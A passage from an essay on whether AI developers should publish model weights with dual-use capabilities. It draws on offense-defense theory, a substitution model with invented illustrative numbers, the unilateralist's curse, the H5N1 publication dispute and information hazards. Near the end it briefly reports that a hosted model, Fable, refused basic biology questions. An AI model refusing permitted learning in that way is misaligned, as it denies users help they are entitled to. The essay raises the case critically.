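*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks more narrowly whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. It followed the dispute over GPT-2, in which many researchers borrowed arguments from computer security. For example, Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who copied GPT-2, criticised OpenAI's delay of several months because people who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it.

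In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, how much a published discovery helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It helps most when attackers are skilled enough to apply the discovery but could not have made it themselves. An amateur may not understand it, and a large intelligence agency may already know it. How much the discovery helps defenders depends on whether an effective fix exists, how many people will work on the fix and how easily it reaches everyone who needs it.

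There is a reasonable case for publishing software flaws once the manufacturer has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, it usually removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves.

A weakness in the human body is different because publishing a method for making a new virus does not give anyone a vaccine, and for some viruses a vaccine may be out of reach. There is still no HIV vaccine, more than 40 years after scientists identified the virus. Publication might be defensible if doctors could develop a treatment quickly, but they would still have to produce and deliver it to millions of people.

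Physical security can be almost as hard to repair. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse exploited weaknesses that are hard to fix, more like flaws in locks than flaws in software. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and which nobody can fix. Automatic detection helps less than it seems to, because attackers can train their systems to avoid it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant share of cases. They deliberately left out its scientific and economic benefits, so they were not judging openness as a whole.

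Their framework is harder to apply to today's models because one set of weights can hold both kinds of knowledge. The same model may help people find software flaws, which programmers can patch, and work with pathogens, which can't be patched. A developer can't release the first ability without the second unless it has kept the dangerous biology out of the model, for example by removing it from the training data.

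Even for software, releasing a model that finds flaws is different from disclosing a single flaw. If the model finds 500 flaws in a program whose volunteers can repair 50 a month, the repairs will take ten months. Each patch may be easy to write, but until the repairs are finished, attackers with the same model can choose among the remaining flaws.

### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose attackers attempt a certain kind of serious attack 200 times a year, and 1.0% of attempts succeed. If a developer publishes its model's weights, attackers' use of the model raises the success rate to 1.4%, but defenders' use brings it down to 1.2%. Another company will publish an equivalent model in four months, so the developer's choice affects only the roughly 67 attempts made before then.

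The developer could also give the model only to selected defenders first. If they achieve the same reduction of 0.2 percentage points and nothing leaks, the success rate falls to 0.8%.

| Choice | Success rate | Successful attacks in four months | Difference from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold from everyone | 1.0% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Publish the weights | 1.2% | 0.80 | 0.13 more |
| Give to defenders first | 0.8% | 0.53 | 0.13 fewer |

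Giving the model to defenders first is the best choice for security, and publishing it is the worst. An average of 0.13 additional successful attacks means roughly a one-in-eight chance that the release lets an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the attack would do. If each success costs $10 million, the expected cost is $1.3 million, and four months of earlier access for thousands of hospitals and companies could easily be worth more. But if each success kills 10,000 people, the release causes about 1,300 expected deaths, and it is hard to think of a commercial benefit that would justify that.

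The ranking depends most on the assumption that selected defenders achieve as much as all defenders together. Suppose publication also reaches thousands of volunteer programmers and small companies that no developer would have thought of inviting. If all the defenders together cut the success rate by 0.7 points instead of 0.2, it falls from 1.4% to 0.7%. Publishing the weights then prevents 0.2 attacks, which is more than giving them to selected defenders prevents. In general, publication is better if the additional defenders lower the rate by more than the model's help to attackers raises it, which in this example is 0.4 points.

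The example also assumes that publication does not increase the number of attempted attacks. If it raised the number from 200 to 300 a year, there would be 1.2 successful attacks in four months instead of 0.8, and the harm from publishing would be four times as large.

Another assumption is that withholding the model keeps it from attackers. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has stolen the weights and carries out most of the attacks. Withholding the model from everyone is then the worst option, because only the attackers are using it, and 1.4% of attacks succeed. The rate falls to 1.2% if the developer either publishes the model or gives it to selected defenders.

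### A model of who is delayed

Commey's paper models this last possibility mathematically. Withholding a model protects people only if it delays attackers, and some attackers have other ways of getting a similar one. They can steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. A small hospital or a volunteer programmer usually has fewer such options.

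The model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries can look for a substitute when a developer withholds its model. Opportunistic attackers mostly cannot, so they depend on public release. Defenders are spread across many organisations. The developer can choose among four policies:

- keep the model under its own control;
- give it to selected defenders for a time and then publish it;
- publish the weights with safeguards;
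- publish them with minimal restrictions.

Each policy's welfare score is its total benefits over time minus its harms, with less weight given to the distant future, minus a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. The harm increases with the gap between what adversaries can do and what defenders can prevent, and with opportunistic misuse.

The central variable is λ (lambda), the rate at which a group finds a substitute while the developer withholds the model. The average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If an immediate release would give the group a capability worth *q*, the release therefore adds, on average:

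*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

With the starting values, 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would still be without a substitute after one year. If the capability is equally useful to both, release adds more to the defenders. Withholding therefore gives sophisticated adversaries better access than defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster, that is, when their λ is higher.

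Meeting this condition is not enough to make release the better choice. Opportunistic attackers have a λ close to zero, so they gain almost the full value of the AI model. A capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still benefits them more because the AI model is five times as useful to them. In a simplified version of Commey's formal model, publication can be better than control above a certain rate of substitution, but not if opportunistic misuse or irreversible harm is severe enough.

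The model also gives the chance that selected defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's starting values, defenders need about five months on average to deploy protection, and a head start of four months succeeds about half the time. This weakens the example with 200 attempts, which is based on defenders benefiting immediately. At Commey's speed, they would have protection for only about a third of the four months on average, so giving them the model first would prevent 0.04 attacks instead of 0.13. If defenders are equally slow after a public release but attackers are not, publishing would add 0.22 attacks instead of 0.13.

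Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards scored highest in the most combinations (43.6%), followed by giving defenders a head start (31.3%), control (18.3%) and publishing with minimal restrictions (6.8%). Safeguards helped because they deterred casual misuse, even though sophisticated users could remove them. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions and are not probabilities. With wider ranges, control scored highest in 32.3% of combinations, almost as often as publishing with safeguards.

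The starting values also favour openness. They set the general benefits of publishing weights with safeguards, which include privacy, competition and local control, at about four times those of controlled access. When Commey made this advantage small, controlled access was best in 31.5% of cases, compared with 6.5% when it was large. A reader who doubts the benefits of openness could therefore reach a different answer from Commey, even if they agree about how fast attackers find substitutes.

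The model has other limits. It assumes that each group finds a substitute independently, but a foreign company that publishes a strong model gives one to everybody at once. It treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, though an attacker might do considerable damage with a slightly weaker model. It also takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input, so it can't settle how much weight to give a small chance of a very large disaster. Above all, nobody has measured the rates. Commey lists six missing quantities, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute and how many attackers only a public release would enable. The measured lag of open models behind closed ones is a poor proxy because it shows when an equivalent model appears, not when a particular group can use it.

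The model is most useful for showing what a developer needs to demonstrate. A developer that says withholding gains time should specify who it delays and for how long. If the developer instead says publication helps defenders, it should show that defenders will have working protection before attackers use the published model.

### "Someone else will release it"

Developers often defend a release by saying that an equivalent model will soon be public anyway. This can be correct as a claim about consequences, which is why the example with 200 attempts counts only four months of attacks.

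But the date of another developer's release is a forecast, and a possible long delay can greatly increase the expected harm of publishing now. Suppose there is a 70% chance of an equivalent model in four months and a 30% chance that none appears for two years. The average wait is then 10 months, and publishing now adds an expected 0.33 attacks instead of 0.13. By publishing, a developer may also hasten or help cause the release it calls inevitable, because competitors can build on its weights and may feel pressure to publish something similar.

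Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the argument that others will publish anyway, and instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If five developers with equally dangerous models each publish because they expect the other four to do so, each can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. But if all five had held back, the public would have had none of the models.

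This is a good way to design a rule for an industry, but a less reliable way to predict what happens without one. A careful developer in California cannot make a developer in Beijing follow the rule it wants everyone to follow. If a competitor has already announced that it will publish an equivalent model next week, withholding the developer's own model prevents at most a week of harm. Whether the developer would share the blame for misuse of its own model is a separate, moral question.

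### The unilateralist's curse

Withholding a model works only if every developer with a similar model also withholds theirs. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each follows their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the world.

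Suppose ten careful, well-meaning developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes a dangerous model is about 40%. With 20 developers, it rises to about 64%.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the winner's curse, a similar effect in auctions. The winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the developer that publishes first is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. The unilateralist's curse is worse for open weights than for hosted models, because a provider that realises its mistake can still switch a hosted model off.

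Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. Developers could follow it by discussing the decision and accepting the group's conclusion, or by leaving the decision to a body they all recognise. A developer could also apply the principle without consulting the others. If nine competitors with similar models have chosen not to publish, a tenth that favours publishing has some evidence that it is mistaken.

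One reply is that developers' mistakes are not independent, because developers hire people with similar training and use many of the same tests. If all ten relied on one flawed test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a dangerous release would be 5% instead of 40%. The actual chance is probably in between. If half of each developer's 5% risk came from a shared error and half from its own, the chance would be about 25%. But shared errors also make the proposed remedy less effective, because consulting nine competitors does not help if all nine have made the same mistake. In that case, it would be better for somebody outside the industry to run a different test.

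*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not apply to everyone who can act alone, because a developer that knows about it can demand stronger evidence before publishing. If each of the ten developers cut its chance of a mistaken release from 5% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one made that mistake would fall to about 5%. But a stricter standard also holds back more safe models.

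Deference can suppress good releases in the same way. Suppose a model is safe, each of ten developers has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, and nobody may publish unless all ten agree. There is then a 40% chance that at least one developer blocks a release that would have helped people. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Phil Zimmermann's decision to release PGP is a plausible example of a good unilateral act, since people now rely on strong encryption to shop and bank online.

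A majority vote would do better than either extreme. If release required six of the ten developers to agree, and their errors were independent, they would approve a dangerous model or reject a safe one far less than once in a thousand decisions. Shared errors would make the vote much less reliable. Developers would also be voting on a competitor's product, and could have a commercial reason to call it dangerous.

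## Responsibility for misuse and the right to decide

Developers could vote on whether one of them publishes a model, but the vote would not settle who is to blame if a stranger turns the model into a weapon. Biologists argued about this long before AI developers did. In 2001, Australian scientists who wanted to make mice infertile added a single gene to a mild mousepox virus and accidentally created a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. They published the work, and critics feared that somebody could do the same to smallpox. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, describe the scientist's position as an ethical dilemma because the scientist means only good, but other people may use the results to kill.

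### Does a stranger's crime end the developer's responsibility?

On one view, a free and deliberate wrong by someone else breaks the chain of responsibility. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré traced this principle through the common law in *Causation in the Law* (1959). If a man stabs his neighbour with a kitchen knife, the law holds him responsible, not the shop that sold the knife. The best argument for this view is that if people had to answer for whatever strangers did with their work, the worst strangers would determine what everyone else could write or sell.

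The rival view is that suppliers are also responsible for harm if they could foresee it, supplied the means for it and could have prevented it with reasonable precautions. In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out to get wallpaper and left the door unlocked, although the owner had asked him to secure it. A thief came in and stole her jewellery. The court made the decorator pay because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. This did not make the thief less guilty, and blaming a careless supplier does not excuse the attacker either, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

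On this view, a developer would answer for its own decision, not for murder. If it had a good justification, it would have to explain itself but would not deserve blame.

Under both views, the author of an ordinary chemistry textbook is not to blame if a reader uses it to poison somebody. Suppose the book has 500,000 readers and 1 in 100,000 wants to poison somebody. The author can expect five such readers but cannot identify them, and they could learn the same chemistry elsewhere. Withholding the book would hurt the other readers far more than it would hinder those five. A publisher's purpose can change that judgment. In 1997, a US appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals.

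A seller of general tools, such as fertiliser or drones, is in a similar position to the textbook author but meets the customers and can notice warning signs. EU law requires sellers of certain chemicals used in bomb-making to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. A seller who follows such rules has done what we can reasonably expect, even if a careful terrorist still manages to buy from them.

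Suppose a man tells a shopkeeper that he is going to kill his neighbour, and the shopkeeper sells him an axe. On a strict version of the first view, the shopkeeper is not responsible, because the killing is still the buyer's free act. Hardly anyone would accept that. Defenders of the view can reply that the shopkeeper has become an accomplice, but then his responsibility depends on what he knew, and the buyer's freedom no longer excuses him.

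A hosted model is a general tool, but its provider can learn that particular users are using it to cause harm. Anthropic could not have known in advance who would use Claude to work on a drone swarm. Once it had linked nine accounts to the project, continuing to serve them would have meant knowingly helping to build a weapon.

The developer of an open-weight model is more like the textbook author, since it never learns who its users are. But unlike a textbook, the model can write an exploit for someone who lacks the skill. The developer has also chosen a form of release that prevents it from finding out about misuse, perhaps for good reasons such as users' privacy. Still, not knowing individual users does not fully excuse a developer that knew some would be dangerous and could have kept the model hosted.

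### What double effect settles

The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence. It holds that causing a serious harm can be permissible as a side effect of doing good, even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. The traditional version has four conditions:

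- the act is good in itself, or at least neutral;
- the person does not intend the harm;
- the good does not come about through the harm;
- the good is important enough to justify the harm.

One way to test intention is to ask whether the plan would have failed if nobody had come to harm. A developer that publishes a model for hospitals and researchers would still achieve its aim if no attacker downloaded it, so it meets the first three conditions. A company that published a hacking model to create demand for its own security software would not meet them, because its plan would depend on attacks.

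However, the shopkeeper with the axe also passes the test of intention. He wants the money, and would be just as happy if the buyer went home and chopped wood. He fails the fourth condition, because the price of an axe cannot justify a death. Double effect therefore shows that an ordinary developer does not intend the harm, which matters for how severely we judge the developer, but a developer can act very wrongly without any bad intention.

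The doctrine has no formula for judging when the good is important enough. Philosophers have mostly applied it to harms that are direct and nearly certain, such as civilian deaths from the bombing of a munitions factory. Misuse of a model is less certain because it depends on another person's decision. A less likely harm should count for less, but developers still need to estimate its probability, and nobody has a reliable estimate for catastrophic misuse.

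In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must not only avoid intending civilian deaths but also try to reduce them, even at some risk to themselves. An AI developer can take similar precautions by testing the model with its safeguards removed, keeping dangerous biology out of the training data and giving defenders a head start. These steps take time and money, so the risk to the developer is mostly commercial. A developer that skipped a cheap and effective precaution to beat a competitor could not defend itself by saying that it meant well.

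### "If we do not, others will" as an excuse

Developers use this claim as a forecast and also as an excuse, arguing that they are not to blame because the harm would have happened anyway.

A shopkeeper who knowingly arms a killer is not excused because a shop across the road would also have sold the man an axe. The victim is no worse off because of the sale, but the shopkeeper still chose to arm him. If the excuse worked, neither shop would be to blame, since each could say the other would have sold the axe.

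The British philosopher Bernard Williams invented a harder case in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological weapons but can get a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only the results matter, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

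Some developers justify building dangerous models by arguing that less careful companies will lead if they stop, which is also the argument for George taking the job. This can be a good reason only if their participation improves the outcome. George would have to slow the weapons work. A developer that publishes first because a worse release is coming would have to show that its own version is safer or that it gave defenders time to prepare. The argument does not justify publishing an equally dangerous model with equally weak safeguards.

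### The dispute over H5N1

In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had mutated the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had obtained similar results. The US government had funded both studies, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Few people were known to have caught H5N1, but more than half of them had died.

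Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits for vaccines and the monitoring of wild viruses did not justify the security risk. The board's chair said the board did not want to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the recommendation was only advice because the board had no legal authority over publication.

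Two months later, a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva ended with 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries calling for full publication. The board examined revised manuscripts in March 2012 and reversed its position, voting unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Members now thought the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. They also changed their minds because, as board member Ken Berns explains in *One Study, Two Paths*, no good international system existed for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

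This practical problem is easier to solve with AI, because a provider can end a biologist's access to a hosted model, but nobody can take back the withheld pages of a paper after sharing them. Somebody still has to check who the biologist is, a job no agency wanted in 2012.

The US government also issued an oversight policy that March, so that officials and universities would look for dangerous experiments before anyone had written them up. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014) consider assessing risks and benefits probably the most complicated part of carrying out the policy (*Biosecurity Policy in the US*). An early review at least leaves more choices. Once Fouchier had the virus and had announced it, the board could only argue about whether to publish the details.

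### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a skilled person can work out the details. An attention hazard can arise from already public information, because an attacker has many methods to choose from and a prominent warning shows which ones are worth trying.

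Removing the mutations from the H5N1 papers would have reduced the data hazard but not the idea hazard, since Fouchier had already announced that the virus could spread between mammals. The months of public argument also created an attention hazard.

A published model can create all three hazards. It can supply details, suggest an approach and tell users which of several approaches is most promising, and it adapts its answers to their questions. Removing a dangerous method from a model is harder than deleting a paragraph from a paper, because engineers cannot reliably find and remove the numbers that encode it. Announcements about a model can be hazardous even if the developer withholds the model itself. When Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system, it warned defenders but also told attackers that a model could find such flaws.

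Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He does not weigh the hazards of information against its benefits, so his categories can help a developer list what a release or announcement would reveal, but not decide whether to go ahead.

### Who should decide?

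Miller and Selgelid compare five ways of controlling dual-use biology, from leaving everything to researchers to giving the government the final say. The last column of the table adds the closest counterpart in AI.

| Option | Who decides on publication | Their verdict | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher autonomy | Individual researchers and editors | Reject | A laboratory that posts weights without any review |
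| Institutional control | Researchers and editors at universities; elsewhere, the company or government laboratory | Reject | A developer that follows only its own safety framework |
| Institutions and government together | Same as above, but with compulsory training, staff checks and licences for risky technology | Defensible | The Californian, New York and Illinois laws, though they require no licences |
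| Independent authority | A body of scientists, security experts and ethicists | Defensible | None yet, though Toh and Jain have proposed a public body |
| Government control | The government | Reject | The June 2026 letter on Fable 5 |

Developers know their models best and can fix one they host within hours, but they lack some of the information needed to judge the risk. Miller and Selgelid point out that the danger of the mousepox paper depended on whether terrorists could obtain smallpox, and that information about stocks left over from the Soviet weapons programme was secret. The scientists and editors had to decide without it. Likewise, an AI company can test its model's knowledge of pathogens but may have no idea who is trying to buy pathogens. The company also profits from releasing the model or from keeping it closed, and the people an attack would harm cannot vote its executives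 out.

**Governments** have access to intelligence that companies lack, and voters hold them responsible for public safety. The objection is that officials tend to overvalue security, because people will blame them for an attack but rarely for a discovery that their restrictions prevented. Miller and Selgelid also expect governments to try to extend their control. A government answers only to its own citizens, but the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to every foreign national, none of whom could vote in US elections.

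Researchers understand the science and sometimes restrain themselves. About 40 flu researchers began a year-long moratorium on the H5N1 experiments in January 2012, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. But they did so only after a public outcry, and scientists build their careers on publishing. Some think scientists may decide what to study and publish without morally appraising how people will probably use it, a view that *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) calls "scientific isolationism". The most plausible defence is a division of labour, in which scientists produce knowledge and governments prevent its misuse. This defence works only if governments can act after publication, which they usually cannot do with open weights.

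Germany had a similar argument about self-regulation. Its Ethics Council recommended a national law on dangerous research, while the National Academy of Sciences and the main research funder preferred to let scientists regulate themselves through research ethics committees. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, argues that professional self-governance is not enough to protect biosecurity. One reason for doubt is that these committees exist mainly to protect study participants, whereas a dangerous pathogen threatens the wider public.

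An **independent authority** could combine scientific and security expertise without selling models or running an army. Under Miller and Selgelid's proposal, its members would have security clearance, and the government could not normally overrule it. Miller and Selgelid admit that researchers might avoid important subjects if the authority could stop them from publishing. An AI authority would also have to recruit experts from the few companies it supervised, and those experts might hope to return to them. Its decisions would not bind foreign developers. An international body could cover more countries, but the WHO has avoided this role in biology. *Antipodal Biosecurity?* concludes that the WHO lacks the resources and the will.

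On balance, an independent authority is best placed to decide whether to publish the weights of the most dangerous models, because publication is irreversible and affects people who are neither the developer's customers nor the government's voters. The authority should answer to a parliament, publish its criteria and let developers appeal. Companies are better placed to decide on hosted models, under rules that a regulator enforces, because a provider can still correct or withdraw them. Neither arrangement would solve the unilateralist's curse while developers elsewhere were free to publish.

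### Fairness to people without access

The H5N1 dispute also raised a question of fairness. Fouchier's team had started with a virus from Indonesia, which had stopped sharing its samples with the WHO a few years earlier because it feared it could not afford the resulting vaccines. In 2011, WHO members agreed on a system for sharing both viruses and benefits. If the journals had redacted the papers, Indonesia would have had to ask for the results of research on a virus it had supplied.

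Restricted release of AI has a similar effect. A hospital in a poor country may run the same software as a large American bank and face the same attackers, but only the bank gets the model that finds the flaws. Selective access can be defended because a developer can vet only so many organisations at first, and the hospital benefits if a partner repairs software they both use. These are good reasons to invite the people who maintain widely used software before companies that will scan only their own systems, but they don't justify leaving out a hospital that meets the same security conditions as the bank. Excluded organisations should be able to see the criteria, appeal the decision, and get the repairs even if they never get the model.

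Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, go further. They want institutions to have a veto over the transfer and deployment of AI research when there is a credible risk of military or other abusive use, and communities exposed to that use would share the power to block it. The veto would not cover publication. They argue that long chains of researchers, universities, funders and buyers let everyone blame somebody else. In their simple model, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

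α^(*n* − 1) / *n*

where *n* is the number of people or organisations in the chain and α is the chance that each coordinates with the others. With their default values of six and 0.95, it is about 13%. A veto raises it to 100%, but only because the model assumes so. The fairness argument does not depend on these numbers. People who may become targets have a strong claim to be heard, and they know things about how armies and police use such systems that developers don't. A veto is harder to justify, because somebody has to choose who speaks for a community, and a country under attack might lose access to a defensive system because of an objection from people it does not endanger.

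### Freedom of expression

A developer can withhold its own model without censoring anyone, but freedom of expression becomes an issue when a government stops the developer from publishing. Liberals have good reason to distrust governments that decide what people may know. Miller and Selgelid start from a presumption against such restrictions, but they think it can be overridden. They imagine a researcher who finds an easy way to make a microbe as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. Publishing the method before there is a vaccine could be catastrophic, so they would limit access to the scientists developing one.

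In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a government may not ban an argument because it might persuade people that violence is worthwhile, since anyone it persuaded would be acting on their own judgement. He thought the government may ban leaflets that explain how to make nerve gas from household ingredients, because these supply the means to do harm. On this principle, a state could restrict a model's instructions for growing a pathogen but not its defence of a revolution.

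The reply is that a general model's weights contain both political argument, such as a defence of revolution, and instructions for making weapons, so a ban on publishing them suppresses much legitimate speech along with the dangerous part. The filters on hosted models also block people who only want to learn, as Fable's users found when it refused basic biology questions. A state should therefore have to show that a narrower measure, such as removing certain data before training, would not work, and explain its decision to a court. Unlimited official discretion troubled the judges in the litigation over encryption.

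### When the state wants the weapon for itself

A government that restricts a model as too dangerous may want it for its own weapons. Miller and Selgelid raised this problem in biology, where a government may want dual-use research to go ahead but keep the findings secret. In AI, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify for early government access. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers and has kept software flaws secret to do so. It should therefore warn the public about the danger of a model that finds thousands of flaws, but it would also like to have that model as a tool.

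The best reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that states may legitimately keep weapons, such as tanks, that private citizens may not. An army also has legal and political oversight that a criminal lacks. A supplier may still refuse to take part in some military uses, but its refusal does not give everyone else a right to the model.

This reply justifies different rules for armies and private individuals, but not letting the agency that benefits from secrecy also judge the danger. State secrets also leak. Bostrom describes how an enemy can obtain the results of a country's military research and use them against it. In 2017, hackers published an attack tool that the NSA had built to exploit a flaw in Windows. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

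A civilian body without offensive operations should therefore test new models and decide on restrictions. By default, it should report the flaws it finds to the software's makers. An intelligence agency that wants to keep a flaw secret should have to persuade someone outside the agency.
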